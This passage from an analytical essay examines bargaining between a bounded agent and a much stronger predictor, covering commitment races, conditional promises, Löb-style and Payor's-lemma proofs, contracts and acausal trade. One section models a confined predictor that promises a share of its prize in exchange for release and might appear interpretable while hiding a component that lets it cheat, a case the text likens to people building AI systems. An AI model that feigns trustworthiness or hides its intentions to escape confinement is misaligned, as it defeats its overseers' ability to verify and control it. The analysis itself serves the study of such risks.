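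A more optimistic answer is that agents can make early commitments unprofitable. Someone who demands 6 of the 10 dollars in the Ultimatum Game averages less than 5 against Samin's rule, however early they commit. But the rule won't deter a party that considers 6 dollars fair and has committed to it, and the two then fail to agree about one time in six. Greater intelligence on both sides might not help either. Go players don't find it easier to beat copies of themselves as they improve, and better bargainers may likewise get better at both coordinating and taking advantage of each other.

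An agent could reduce the danger by thinking about bargaining in general before considering what particular opponents will do. Another proposal is to delay every commitment for a fixed period before it becomes binding. Until then, each party can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. A bounded agent could read the commitments and check the dates, but it couldn't rule out that a stronger party had already bound itself in secret. The parties might also race over the decision to withdraw.

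### Promises the weaker party can't check

The agent can deter a threat just by having its response predicted, but to cooperate conditionally it also needs to know what the predictor will do. Suppose they play Fortnow and Whang's Prisoner's Dilemma once (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other). The predictor promises that it will cooperate if and only if it foresees that the agent will cooperate. Let $h$ be the agent's credence that the promise is true, and assume the agent expects the predictor to defect if it is false. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3h$ and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the agent should cooperate if $h$ is above one third.

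But the predictor can also foresee this. If the agent will cooperate because $h$ is high enough, the predictor gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by keeping its promise, so it has a reason to raise $h$ but no reason to be trustworthy. The bounded version of Löb's theorem avoids this problem for programs that can read each other's code and find short enough proofs about it. An agent that can't read the predictor's code can't find such a proof.

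An agent doesn't earn good treatment just because the other party predicts it or uses a similar decision theory. If someone puts a million dollars in box B regardless of what the agent will do, an agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, and an updateless agent will. An updateless agent also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless it expects enough of its other partners to hold that against it. It cooperates when its partner's act depends on its own. A stronger party that reasons this way will exploit a weaker one that cooperates regardless of what it gets in return.

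To see how much dependence a bargain needs, suppose the predictor is locked up and the agent has the key. Once free, the predictor will gain a large prize, and it promises the agent a share $s$. Let $H$ be the probability that the agent releases a predictor that will keep this promise, and $T$ the probability that it releases one that will break it. Keeping the promise is worth $(1-s)H$ to the predictor, and breaking it is worth $T$, as fractions of the prize. Keeping it pays only if

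$$\frac{H-T}{H} > s.$$

If the promised share is half, the agent must be more than twice as likely to release a predictor that will keep its word than one that will break it. Suppose instead that the agent releases a predictor because it looks trustworthy and even a 50 percent chance of half the prize is better than nothing. Then it releases every predictor that looks the same, so $H = T$, and each of them does best to break the promise. As with a track record, the outcome depends on how well the agent distinguishes between cases.

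Asking for a smaller share makes the condition easier to meet. For a 1 percent share, $T$ only has to be slightly below 99 percent of $H$. But a much stronger party can study how the agent carried out its inspection. If it sees that the agent looked in the wrong place, it knows that its own intention to cheat did not affect whether it was released, so it does not need to hand over even a tiny share.

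The predictor has a reason to make itself understandable if the agent will otherwise keep it locked up, but it has a stronger reason to seem understandable while planning to cheat. It could include a small component that an equally powerful party can interpret but the agent can't, then cooperate with parties that understand the component and cheat the agent. An agent that understands most of the predictor may therefore miss the part that determines whether it cheats. Where the weaker party is also the designer, as with people building an AI system, the knowledge needed to verify such a bargain might be enough to build a system that helps without one.

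### Arguments and contracts simpler than either party

Some proposed bargains don't even require contact. LessWrong's *acausal trade*, an entry in the forum's reference pages, describes trade between agents that can't interact and may have to guess whether the other exists. In many accounts, each simulates the other, which leads to simulations within simulations. A short argument about both parties can avoid this, as in a result called Payor's Lemma. Let $x$ be "both parties cooperate", and let each party follow the rule of cooperating if it can prove that $\Box x \to x$, meaning "if $x$ is provable, then $x$ is true". The proof system can then establish

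$$\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x,$$

and $x$ follows in six lines:

1. If $x$ is true, then $\Box x \to x$ is true, by ordinary logic.
2. So if $x$ is provable, $\Box x \to x$ is provable.
3. If $\Box x \to x$ is provable, both parties cooperate, which is the assumption about their rules.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give $\Box x \to x$.
5. The system has now proved $\Box x \to x$, so it can also prove that this is provable.
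6. By line 3, both parties cooperate.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a specially constructed sentence that refers to its own provability. A bounded agent can check all six lines however powerful the other party is. Line 3 is the difficult one, because the agent must also establish that the stronger party follows the rule.

The same form of argument might support norms among many parties instead of a deal between two. An agent would ask which rules a wide range of parties would accept if they all considered the same question. One candidate is a rule against entering another party's territory without its consent, since almost every party has something it wants others to leave alone. A bounded agent can check that such a rule is simple and that it would accept the rule itself, but not that others obey it. A party strong enough to have nothing to fear from the others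 has less reason to accept the rule.

Agents could also use a contract, a small program that both parties allow to influence their acts. For two agents that must press the same button, it might read, "If both have signed, press green." A more elaborate contract could choose acts for all the signers based on who had signed. Each party would decide whether to sign by examining the contract, without having to predict everything the other might do. A weak agent could read a short contract and run it on test cases, but it would still need evidence that the stronger party had signed and would follow the program's output.

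Some suggested trades have neither a negotiation nor a check on delivery. Suppose an agent finds evidence that an ancient civilisation liked to have apples in certain places, and that its unseen descendants would give 50 dollars to the agent's favourite charity in return for one. The apple costs 1 dollar. Defenders of such trades point out that every trade involves some uncertainty, so the agent can discount the payment accordingly. But the discount has to reflect the difference the apple makes. Let $w$ be the probability of the donation if the agent places the apple, and $v$ the probability if it doesn't. The trade is worthwhile only if

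$$50(w-v) > 1,$$

which means that $w - v$ must be above 0.02.

If the descendants never look for the apple and donate because they expect someone like the agent to place it, the agent may get the donation even without placing it. In that case $w$ equals $v$, unless their expectation depends on what this agent does. There may also be other unseen parties that dislike apples and would give money to a cause the agent opposes, and the agent may have no reason to think them less likely. The agent knows what the apple costs, but it never sees the result of any such trade, so it can't use past results to correct its estimate of $w - v$.
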